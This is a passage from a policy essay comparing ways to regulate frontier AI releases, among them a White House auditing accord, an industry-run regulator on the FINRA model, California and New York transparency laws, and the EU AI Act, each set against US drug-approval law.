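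The informal process was at least fast. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, a tenth of the time the FDA is allowed for reviewing a drug application. A fair hearing with written evidence would probably have taken longer, and meanwhile the model would have been either off the market or, if the government was right, in the hands of attackers. The risk of delay is a reason to set short deadlines in law, but it doesn't explain why officials could not have put their evidence in writing.

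Cato and Anthropic both responded by asking Congress to act. Cato wants a narrow law that limits what officials can do, while Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In May, when the order seemed to have been abandoned after the ceremony was cancelled, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without settled rules the government would still intervene, but through private channels and on terms it made up each time. The order was later signed, but it did not prevent this kind of intervention.

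### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord set no dates.

They agreed on dates in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

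This order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with public accounting rules that apply to every company. Here each developer is to have "internal" standards, so a company with weak standards could pass its audit while a more careful company failed to meet its own strict ones. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing.

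The audits could still be useful, because an outsider who works inside a company for months can see things that a government tester with four days cannot, such as whether staff ignored a warning or ran a model without the promised monitoring. This addresses some of the worry that developers hide evidence, provided the auditor can report it to somebody who will act. But the published deadlines do not require the companies to give the findings to the government or the public. The auditor cannot stop a release, although the board could. A company that abandons the accord breaks a public promise but no law, and some large AI companies, including Amazon, have not signed it.

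The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law could set common standards, let officials see the reports and punish companies that mislead their auditors. Such a law would create a serious inspection system, but it would amount to licensing only if a bad report could delay a release.

### A regulator run by the industry

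AI companies could instead run their own regulator under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for about 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

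An AI body on this model could hire engineers at industry salaries and revise its tests without the months of review that federal rules require. Its power to stop a release would depend on whether membership was compulsory, since a developer that disliked a decision could leave a voluntary body. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. If Congress made membership compulsory for frontier developers, the AI body would in effect license companies, and could also insist on seeing test results before a release.

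The comparison with finance is imperfect because FINRA has thousands of members and no single firm dominates it, whereas a body for frontier AI might have six members. Each would judge its direct competitors, and might be tempted either to delay their models or to review them leniently in return for the same treatment. The government supervisor would have to be strong enough to overrule the members, so it would need to hire many of the experts that an industry-run body was supposed to make unnecessary.

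Courts may also limit what a private regulator can do by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that much government power without supervision. A private AI regulator would probably also need a federal agency to confirm its most serious penalties.

### State transparency laws

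California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

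The law requires a developer to follow a plan that it writes itself, and does not prescribe any particular test. The state can penalise the developer for departing from the plan but not for choosing an easy one. The developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so officials have no time to object beforehand, and they have no power to block the release. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered.

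SB 53 nevertheless gives the public more than the federal framework does. Anyone can read the plans and reports, so researchers can point out gaps. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Together, those two provisions may matter more than the fine, because an employee often knows when a published report is wrong. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, which a licence for release would not cover.

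California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required annual outside audits and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that omits the ban and more closely follows the law California enacted. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, and each repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

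The bans in the earlier versions would not have been licences either, because a developer would have decided for itself whether its model was too dangerous, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. The 1906 drug law worked in roughly this way.

These laws may not last. A bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal system and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress replaced the state laws with a voluntary framework, the public would lose the reports without getting anything comparable.

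### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of these systems, although it does not require a licence for general-purpose models. Its rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documents, give information to firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models.

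The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

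A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send the Commission a report on each such model around the time of its release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to the FDA's authority over drugs already on sale than anything in American AI law. The developer must also produce the evidence, as a drug company does, and the legal grounds for a penalty are public.

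The table compares these systems with the 1962 drug law.

| System | Is testing required? | Who sees the results? | Can anyone stop a release? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | Yes, by set methods | The FDA | Yes, and no release without approval | It can't sell the drug |
| US framework, 2026 | No | Officials and chosen partners | Not under the framework, but officials have used other powers | No stated penalty |
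| White House accord | Outside audits, but no set tests | The auditor and the company | Only the company | It breaks a voluntary promise |
| Industry-run regulator | If the body's rules require it | The body and its supervisor | Only if membership is compulsory | A fine or expulsion |
| California and New York | The developer follows its own plan | The public sees summaries; the state gets incident reports | No | A fine |
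| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The Commission | Mainly after release | A large fine; possible withdrawal |

The EU's approach works best when a mistake is reversible. If the Commission found that a closed model helped criminals attack power grids, it could have the developer cut off European customers while it investigated. The Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, which the American framework leaves out. However, recalling an open-weight model could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.
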